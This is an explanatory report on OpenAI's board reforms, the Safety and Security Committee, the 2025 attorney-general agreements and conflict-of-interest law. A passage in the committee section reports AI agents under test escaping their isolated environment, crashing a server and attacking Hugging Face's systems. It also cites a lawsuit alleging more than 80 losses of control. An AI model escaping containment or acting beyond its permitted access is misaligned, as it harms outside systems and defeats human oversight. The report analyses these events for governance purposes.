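# OpenAI's March 2024 governance reforms and Sam Altman's return to the board

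## What OpenAI's board announced on 8 March 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco organisation that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 8 March 2024 its board of directors announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It also elected three new directors and gave a seat to Sam Altman, the chief executive, less than four months after an earlier board had dismissed him as chief executive and as a director. Altman also invests heavily in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Much of the interest in the reforms is therefore in whether the board can tell when he stands to gain from a deal and keep him out of the decision.

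### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its leaders decided that the computing power and staff they wanted would cost billions of dollars, so they set up a business arm, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money in the first round, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the business, and everyone who invested or worked there agreed in writing that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake.

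Investors got no votes on the board under this arrangement. Microsoft, the main backer, had invested $13 billion (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*), but it had no more say over the board in 2023 than the venture capital firms did. Fortune (2023) wrote that the board answered to no one, which was true of investors, but state attorneys general supervise charities and so had some authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit still controlled the business after a restructuring in October 2025. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

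A nonprofit's directors owe it two legal duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to give the matter the attention a sensible person would. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia law blog, explains that OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders and that its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that directors of a charity also may not take a share of its earnings.

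A conflict of interest arises when someone who decides for an organisation could gain personally from the decision. For example, if OpenAI bought electricity from a company partly owned by one of its directors, a higher price would cost OpenAI money and make the director richer. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the director tells the board about the stake, stays out of the discussion and the vote, and leaves the decision to colleagues with no personal stake in it. This only works after disclosure, because the board cannot exclude a director over a shareholding it doesn't know about.

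Boards also rely on independent directors, who are not employees and have no tie that seems likely to compromise their judgment. Which ties are too close is partly a matter of opinion. Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, launched Sierra, a startup that builds AI chatbots for businesses, the following February. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman had given up his OpenAI seat in 2023 to avoid the appearance of conflicts with other AI startups, but Taylor saw no inherent conflict. He told Fortune (2024) that his job at OpenAI was governance, not day-to-day operations, and promised to recuse himself wherever the two businesses might overlap. OpenAI lists Taylor as independent, along with Adam D'Angelo, a director who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sierra's and Quora's chatbots both depend partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Los Angeles Times'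 *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

OpenAI had had a form of recusal rule since 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business arm at a time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. As OpenAI described it then, the rule covered only stakes in OpenAI itself. Altman holds no direct equity there, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). His possible conflicts came from shares in other companies.

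### The firing and the return

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outside directors were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. The statement contained no examples. The complaint concerned the duty of care, as described above, because directors have trouble informing themselves when they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

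The board had the legal power to fire Altman but turned out to have little other power. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) reports that Microsoft, which learned of the decision a minute before the public did, announced that it would hire Altman and others from OpenAI to lead a new research unit. Brockman quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI said it had an agreement in principle for his return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*.

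Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired an initial board of three with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the previous board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Taylor promised a larger board, a better governance structure and a review of the firing under an independent committee of the board. Its members were Taylor and Summers, who had both gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. In December they hired the law firm WilmerHale.

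### What the old board did not know

Some of the directors who voted to remove Altman were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Business Today relayed in April 2026. They felt that they could not assess how he might gain from deals he was striking on OpenAI's behalf without proper disclosures. As reported, they did not say that a particular deal had enriched him.

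*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it. In May 2024, Toner said publicly that he had never told the board he owned the fund (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). Toner had lost her own board seat in the dispute, which is a reason for some caution about her account. Still, she could be right that Altman did not disclose his ownership even if he did not benefit from the fund.

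### The four measures

The governance part of the announcement that OpenAI posted on 8 March 2024 is a list of four items, each a line or two long:

- New corporate governance guidelines, which are a board's written rules on its own composition, duties, committees and working methods. OpenAI gave no hint of their contents.
- A stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI described neither the old policy nor the changes to it.
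- A whistleblower hotline, through which all employees and contractors could report anonymously. OpenAI did not name the people who would receive the reports.
- Additional board committees. OpenAI named one, a Mission & Strategy committee, whose job was to advance the organisation's core mission.

It is a little unclear whether OpenAI had already adopted the four measures or only planned to. OpenAI wrote of their "adoption", and Taylor told reporters "We did adopt a number of governance enhancements", according to Axios's account of the press call. The Los Angeles Times, however, described all four as future steps. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI published no guidelines, conflict policy, hotline procedure or committee charter. Reuters, whose report ran in Dawn as *Sam Altman will return to OpenAI’s board with three new directors* (2024), noted in the same passage that the board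 gave few details and that the chief executive was a prolific investor in other companies.

The missing text matters most for the conflict policy, because "strengthening" could describe many different rules. The policy might require directors and officers to list all their holdings every year, or to disclose a conflict only when they notice one themselves. It might or might not cover the investments of spouses and family funds. It might keep a conflicted executive out of the negotiations as well as the vote.

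### The new directors

OpenAI (2024) gave much more detail about people, with a full paragraph on each of the three new directors in a companion post. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, ran the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and before that was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco. She sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer and had earlier been a director of Facebook. Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, had been general counsel of Sony, where she oversaw legal and compliance matters worldwide, and sat on the boards of three listed companies. At one of them, the space company Intuitive Machines, she chaired the nominations and corporate governance committee, as Gerut noted. Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, a director of the online-shop platform Shopify and a former head of the Facebook app.

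Altman and the three new directors brought the board to seven members. In that day's coverage, Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) mistakenly counted eight directors, and Gerut mistakenly wrote that Brockman had also rejoined. The confusion may have come from OpenAI's announcement, which said only that the new directors would work closely with the sitting directors "as well as Greg, Sam, and OpenAI's senior management". Semafor also noted that D'Angelo was the only member of the new board who had voted to oust Altman the previous November.

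On paper, the additions addressed the immediate worry that a chief executive would be judging himself. Six of the seven directors were outsiders, compared with three of six before the firing, and two of the new directors had spent years inside large institutions with established compliance rules. Simo became an OpenAI executive in August 2025, and Summers resigned that November, as Fortune (2025) reported. By June 2026, four of the six outsiders remained: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman.

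### The official account of the firing

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review alongside the reforms. The firm had conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board. It ruled out concerns about how safe and secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the company's finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

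The summary does not mention Altman's personal investments, either among the causes of the firing or among the causes that WilmerHale ruled out. WilmerHale ruled out "OpenAI's finances", but those are separate from Altman's own. The summary is therefore consistent with the Journal's later reporting, since directors who could not find out what their chief executive owned might well lose trust in him. But a reader in March 2024 could not have connected the loss of trust with the stronger conflict policy on the same page. Gerut remarked at the time that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November had accurately recounted its decision and reasons. That confirms what the directors believed about Altman's candour, but does not settle whether they were right.

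OpenAI told Axios that it would reveal nothing about the investigation beyond the blog post. Several outlets took this to mean that it was withholding a full report, but such a report may never have existed. Tech Brew, summarising an April 2026 New Yorker article, reported that the investigation had not produced a written report.

### First reactions

When Axios asked on the press call how OpenAI would change, Taylor cited two of the four measures, the hotline and the mission committee. "The board is not done enhancing the governance of this organization," he said, adding that he expected to recruit more directors. Altman said he was pleased that the whole thing was over, and apologised for a dispute with a former director that he said he could have handled "with more grace and care".

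Toner and McCauley issued their own statement, repeating what they had told the investigators: "deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable". Other critics of Altman doubted that current employees would have spoken candidly to the investigators, since they might fear reprisals without a promise of confidentiality. They also thought his return to the board would make it harder for staff to raise concerns. A hotline addresses the fear of reprisals if employees believe it is anonymous.

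James Park, a UCLA law professor who specialises in corporate governance, was more hopeful. In Business Insider's *OpenAI announces 'improvements' to its governance structure* (2024), he called the larger board a "positive step" and predicted that more independent directors would "help monitor Altman and keep him in check". His praise for the directors assumed that they would get the information they needed to monitor him. The old board also had independent directors, but by the Journal's account they lacked that information. Whether the new directors would get it depended on the conflict policy, and more than two years after the announcement, Business Today reported that the details of the board's safeguards had never become public.

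## Governance guidelines and board committees

Section 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange's Listed Company Manual requires listed companies to post their governance guidelines on their websites and specifies seven subjects the guidelines must cover. OpenAI is not listed, so the rule does not apply to it, but the seven subjects are a reasonable guide to what its unpublished guidelines of March 2024 would contain.

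The best evidence about OpenAI's guidelines comes from a later agreement. When OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta set conditions for not objecting, which the two sides recorded in a memorandum dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Clause 7 bars the company from amending its "Corporate Governance Guidelines" without the nonprofit's written approval. The capital letters suggest that a document with that title exists, but it may not be the 2024 text, since the company was only then taking its new form.

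The table sets the exchange's seven subjects against what outsiders can confirm for OpenAI.

| Subject in the exchange's rule | What outsiders can confirm for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Directors' qualifications, including independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent; OpenAI has not published its standard for judging this |
| Directors' responsibilities | Nonprofit directors must act for the mission, with loyalty and care |
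| Access to managers and independent advisers | The nonprofit can call on the company's staff and research; whether its board has its own lawyers is unknown |
| Directors' pay | No published rule |
| Orientation and continuing education | Yearly training for directors who sit on both boards |
| Management succession | Nothing |
| Yearly evaluation of the board | Nothing |

All the confirmed details here come from the memorandum, and the guidelines themselves may cover more. The lack of confirmed detail on succession stands out because OpenAI's old board named two interim chief executives within three days of firing Altman in November 2023.

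### The committees of 2024

A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns a particular job. Some committees only advise the board, while others can make decisions themselves. OpenAI did not disclose who sat on its March 2024 Mission & Strategy committee or whether the committee could make decisions. It still existed in October 2025, when the memorandum listed it as a committee of the nonprofit's board, but little else about it is public.

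OpenAI has disclosed far more about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that the board had formed the committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all OpenAI projects. It was led by four directors, Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, who had 90 days to produce recommendations. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had run the National Security Agency, joined in June. At this stage the committee could only advise the full board. Altman was also on a committee that would examine his own decisions, since as chief executive he ran the organisation that trains and releases the models.

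OpenAI changed both of these things on 16 September 2024, when it announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Altman and Taylor left, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board that August, became chair. Managers would now brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The board had set out the committee's authority the day before in an unpublished "unanimous written consent", a resolution that all directors sign instead of meeting.

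### What became binding in October 2025

OpenAI's board could undo the committees and policies it announced in 2024. Until the restructuring, no outsider could have enforced those measures themselves, not even the state attorneys general who supervise charities. The restructuring gave two attorneys general leverage, because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described an investigation of a year and a half and "extensive negotiations", and said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

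Clauses 8 to 11 of the memorandum concern the SSC. Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Clause 9 keeps the SSC with the nonprofit and preserves its September 2024 authority, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. Clause 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board, but lets the chair observe all board meetings and see the information directors regularly get. Clause 11 confirms that the SSC can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

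This is a stronger position than the SSC held in 2024, but it has gaps. Abolishing the power to halt releases would presumably breach clause 11. The nonprofit can make other material changes to the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent, as long as it notifies him in advance. The clauses require only the chair to be off the company's board, and nothing in them would stop the nonprofit from putting Altman back on the committee, although the unpublished resolution might.

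Clauses 15 and 16 concern the company's board. Most of its directors must be independent, and the board itself decides whether a director has a tie that could compromise their judgment. Clause 16 commits OpenAI to "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies" and to three company committees made up solely of independent directors:

- Audit & Risk. An audit committee oversees accounts and controls, and OpenAI's also reviews the conflicts of interest of directors and officers.
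- Compensation, which in most companies sets the pay of senior executives.
- Nominating & Governance. Such a committee usually proposes new directors and looks after the guidelines, though at OpenAI the nonprofit makes the appointments.

The memorandum does not define "robust", and OpenAI does not have to publish the guidelines or the conflict policies. It could therefore comply without showing these documents to any outsider except the attorney general.

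The remaining governance clauses are meant to keep the nonprofit distinct from the company and let outsiders see what both are doing. Within a year of the restructuring, one more director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board (clause 14). The company must publish a report showing its progress toward the mission at least once a year (clause 17). Members of the Mission & Strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers must be available every quarter (clause 18). Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each (clause 21). Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give this training together. The officer is a slightly odd choice, because the training should remind directors that their duties are to the mission, and the officer works for the business.

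The guidelines, conflict-of-interest policy and committees of March 2024 therefore gained some legal force, but the fourth measure, the whistleblower hotline, does not appear in the memorandum. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Employees, investors and members of the public are not parties to it, so they would have to persuade the attorney general to act. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the court would decide the remedy.

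Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is a second possible enforcer because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Her conditions closely match California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, compared the two agreements clause by clause and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every governance clause, including those on guidelines, committees, annual reports and training.

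It is less clear whether the attorneys general ended up with more power over OpenAI than before. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that the two officials mainly regulate nonprofits, and that the nonprofit had given up management of the business except on safety and security. In that respect their reach shrank, but they also gained a list of specific obligations and regular meetings at which to ask about them. A breach of a specific obligation, such as failing to publish a report, is easier to establish than directors' disloyalty to a mission.

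### How the safety committee has used its powers

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had on many other occasions asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. Asked about resistance, he said there had been no pushback.

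This is sworn testimony, which makes it better evidence than anything OpenAI has announced, and it shows that the power to delay is more than a formality. It is hard to tell how much more, because Kolter's account, as quoted, does not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. Two formal requests in the 20 months since September 2024 might mean that the company's own safety work was usually good enough, or that the committee seldom asks for much. The lack of pushback is consistent with either explanation.

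Two months later, a serious incident began in a part of OpenAI's work that the known delays had not affected. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

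The SSC's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so decisions of this kind seem to fall within it. But Kolter described a review before release, and OpenAI had not released these models. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee would have stopped the tests if it had known. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

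Outsiders also cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends, because the contract that grants it is not public and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. As of September 2026, it had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

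### Two boards with mostly the same members

When Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September 2026, the nonprofit had ten directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest were David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. OpenAI had appointed them to both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

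OpenAI says that having the same directors on both boards should make the mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because directors who sit in the company's meetings will know more about the business than a separate board would. But the nonprofit controls the company mainly by appointing and removing its directors, and nine of the ten directors would have been deciding whether to remove themselves. Clause 7 has the same weakness, since a company board that wanted to loosen its governance guidelines would need written approval from a nonprofit board with nearly the same members.

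Clause 21 of the memorandum addresses divided loyalties. In 2025 the campaigners doubted that training would be enough, and wrote that even conscientious directors would find it difficult to keep the two roles apart. They also pointed to a financial incentive. The nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Even a director loyal only to the nonprofit could therefore be tempted to favour fast growth over caution.

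Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove the company's directors. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board this way in any 12 months. If votes follow shareholdings, doing so without the nonprofit in October 2025 would have required about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' combined votes, including some from Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company. Such a vote is therefore unlikely, but a director who wanted to slow the company down for the sake of the mission would have to take the possibility into account.

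The campaigners' second complaint was about staff. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that anyone at the nonprofit oversaw the company full-time. The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Yet it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September. Under clause 13, the company must lend the nonprofit whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs. The agreement governing this support is not public either, so the committee may have had help that outsiders cannot see.

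Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial gave the campaigners another reason for concern. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a strange description from the chair of both boards, since a committee of the nonprofit can halt the company's releases. It does not show a breach of the memorandum, however, because a committee can supervise safety without doing research itself.

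Their third complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed how it decides which directors are independent. Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight of its nine directors pass the simple part of the test. By the campaigners' count, however, six of the nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbots both use OpenAI's models.
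- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince run companies that are customers of OpenAI.

If all of these ties counted, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent. The company would then not meet clause 15, and it would have only those directors to fill its three committees.

That standard is probably too strict. Large companies often have directors whose employers buy from them, and the New York Stock Exchange allows this within limits. A director is not independent if he or she works for a business whose payments to or from the listed company exceeded the greater of $1 million and 2% of that business's revenue in any of the past three years. A bank the size of BNY could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year with OpenAI before Vince failed this test. Sierra and Quora are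 far smaller and depend more on OpenAI's models, so Taylor and D'Angelo might well fail it. OpenAI may apply a similar test, a looser one or none at all.

The campaigners also could not find public confirmation that the three committees required by clause 16 existed, or of who sat on them. They marked compliance with that clause as "uncertain" and asked OpenAI to name its independent directors, the standard it applied and the members of each committee in its first annual report. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to their assessment.

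### The deadline of October 2026

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, days after Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not having done so, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. Christiano also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

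Christiano advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will recuse himself from all the center's work on OpenAI and from its evaluations of any company's models. OpenAI disclosed the conflict of interest and the recusals when it announced his appointment.

Christiano is also an unusually outspoken choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's founding resolution and approval contract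 are both unpublished, which makes that standard hard to meet.

Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition, which asked for at least two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter is the other. The appointment fits California's wording less clearly. Clause 14 of the state's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the nonprofit, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone. Both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would leave the company's, but OpenAI added an eleventh director instead. The practical difference is small, since nine of eleven directors now sit on both boards and a transfer would have left eight of ten. Even the campaigners behind the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, accept that the appointment satisfied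 the clause, though they concluded that on board governance OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

Christiano's seat on the SSC may matter more than the numbers on the full board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, two of its five members have no role in governing the company, up from one of four.

Not For Private Gain expected the first annual report around the anniversary of the restructuring, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. This may not be a breach, because Clause 17 calls for reports "at least annually" and gives no date for the first. OpenAI could argue that a report covering 2026 would be soon enough. Until one comes out, the public's only account from OpenAI of how the nonprofit supervises the company is what Kolter and Taylor said in court.

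EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic organisations, has written to Bonta asking him to revisit the agreement, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. Bonta has since sued OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former employees, although the words match a sentence in Christiano's statement.

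The complaint is also relevant to clause 18, in which OpenAI promised the attorney general's office "timely information about its operations". Bonta's lawyers accuse the company of stonewalling, saying it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If they are true, the regular meetings did not give the attorney general the information he needed about the most serious safety failure since the restructuring. He sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. That may be because the unfair-competition law, unlike the memorandum, provides for civil penalties.

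## The conflict-of-interest policy

Clause 16 of the California memorandum commits OpenAI to "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but lets OpenAI decide what they contain. Under most organisations' policies, directors and senior managers declare their outside interests, and someone checks proposed deals against those declarations. A director or manager with an interest in a deal takes no part in the decision. Directors with no stake in it then compare the terms with the market, decide, and record their reasons.

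### From declaration to decision

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company owns 8% of a startup that makes cooling equipment, and the AI company needs cooling for a new data centre.

The chief executive first has to declare the stake, usually on a yearly form. Even an honest executive can leave something out. Startup investors often hold shares through funds, so the executive might list a fund but not the cooling startup inside it. A form filed in January will not show a stake bought in March. Relatives' holdings are also easy to omit. In 2025 Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about a tie-up with OpenAI. His husband had invested in Stoke through their family office, according to Business Today, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A form that covered only Altman's own shares might have missed his husband's investment.

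Someone, typically a company lawyer, then has to notice that the cooling startup is on the list. The engineers and buyers who choose suppliers usually cannot see executives' declarations, so they need to tell the lawyer about the deal early. The lawyer also has to judge whether an 8% stake is large enough to matter. This is awkward when the executive may control the lawyer's pay, which is a good reason to have a board committee make the decision instead.

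A chief executive with a significant stake in a startup withdraws from decisions about it, but often too late. By the time of the vote, the executive may already have suggested the startup, met its founders and told staff that its technology is promising. The employees who assess its bid will know which answer would please their boss. A strict policy therefore requires the executive to withdraw before negotiations start and the negotiators to report to someone else.

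The remaining directors compare the startup's price with the market. They can ask for rival bids on ordinary cooling equipment, but this is much harder for a product that nobody else sells. They can hire an outside expert, although the expert will probably rely on forecasts from the company's own staff. The directors should record their reasons when they decide, because minutes written after a complaint are poor evidence of what the directors knew.

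### Delaware's section 144

OpenAI's nonprofit and the company are both Delaware corporations. Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law deals with transactions between a corporation and its directors or officers, or other businesses in which they have an interest. It does not ban such deals. Since the state amended it in March 2025, it has protected directors and officers from damages and court orders over the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions:

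- Disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. They must know the material facts, including any part the insider played in starting or negotiating it.
- Disinterested shareholders approve the deal in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

If most of the board has an interest in the deal, approval by directors must involve a committee of at least two who do not.

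Under the older version of section 144, a conflict did not by itself make a properly approved deal void, and courts decided case by case how closely to examine the deal. The amendment gives directors firmer protection, but that protection still depends on disclosure. If directors approve a deal without knowing about the chief executive's stake, their approval does not protect the chief executive, who would probably have to show that the deal was fair.

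Section 144 leaves corporations to write their own policies if they want stricter or clearer rules. It does not require yearly declarations or make the insider leave the room. An interest counts as material if one could reasonably expect it to impair a director's objectivity, but the law sets no dollar threshold.

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law applies directly to OpenAI's business now that it is a corporation. Clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) refers to a provision of the company's charter that follows another section of the same law. Before the restructuring, the business consisted largely of limited liability companies, as OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows, so those companies' own agreements would have set most of their rules on conflicts.

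The nonprofit has no shareholders to approve a deal. Its members elect the directors, but OpenAI explains in the same return that the members are the directors themselves.

### The federal tax on excess benefits

Section 4958 of the US tax code penalises a "disqualified person" who receives more from a charity than they give in return. The term covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, their close relatives, and businesses in which such people together hold more than 35%.

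For example, suppose a charity pays one of its directors $10 million for a building worth $7 million. The excess benefit is $3 million, with these consequences:

- The director owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $750,000.
- The director must also return the $3 million to the charity, with interest.
- If the director does not return it in time, a further tax of 200% applies, or $6 million.

A director who repays promptly therefore ends up at least $750,000 worse off than if the price had been fair. One who never repays owes $6.75 million in tax on a $3 million gain. Colleagues who knowingly approved the overpayment face a 10% tax, which would be $300,000 here, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000 per deal.

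A careful board can make the tax less likely. Under Treasury regulations, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) presumes a price is fair if people without a conflict approve it in advance, use data on comparable deals and record their reasons at the time. The IRS can still challenge the price, but it needs evidence to overcome the presumption.

Section 4958 applies to public charities. Private foundations face stricter rules that ban most deals with insiders, even at a fair price. OpenAI's nonprofit qualifies as a public charity according to its 2022 *Form 990*, the annual return that US charities file and must make public. Over five years, 53.64% of its support counted as public, well above the required third.

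### Whether the tax reaches OpenAI's business

Altman's possible conflicts mostly concern deals with OpenAI's business, not with the nonprofit. Under Treasury regulations, a charity can provide an excess benefit indirectly, through an entity it controls. Control means owning more than half of a corporation's stock, by vote or value, or more than half of a partnership's profits or capital.

In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI answered "No" to whether the nonprofit had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), which uses an ownership test similar to the one for the tax on excess benefits. The same return mentioned "maintaining control of the for-profit subsidiaries". Both statements can be true, since the nonprofit controlled the business through its management while owning only a small investment interest. But if OpenAI applied the same ownership test to excess benefits, the tax might not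 have applied to deals made by the business.

The restructuring did not clearly change this. The nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, which is less than a majority by value. It also appoints all the company's directors, but it is unclear whether that right would count as a majority "by vote".

The size of Altman's stakes is another limit. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) put his share of the social media company Reddit at 7.6%. That stake alone would not make Reddit a disqualified person, even if the nonprofit itself were the buyer. Altman might still owe tax on a benefit that reached him through Reddit, but the IRS would have more to prove.

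On its 2024 Form 990, OpenAI's nonprofit also reported no excess-benefit transactions and no business transactions with insiders or entities in which they held at least 35%. These answers reveal little about Altman's outside interests because OpenAI's business signed the contracts that could benefit his startups. The nonprofit had one employee that year and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants.

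The nonprofit has some protection against its own business. OpenAI reported that contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length, on terms that unrelated parties might agree to, or on terms better for the nonprofit. For instance, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 recorded that the nonprofit leased facilities or other assets to the business for $2.4 million, which it listed as fair market value. The arm's-length rule would not stop the business from overpaying one of Altman's companies.

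### What OpenAI has revealed about its policy

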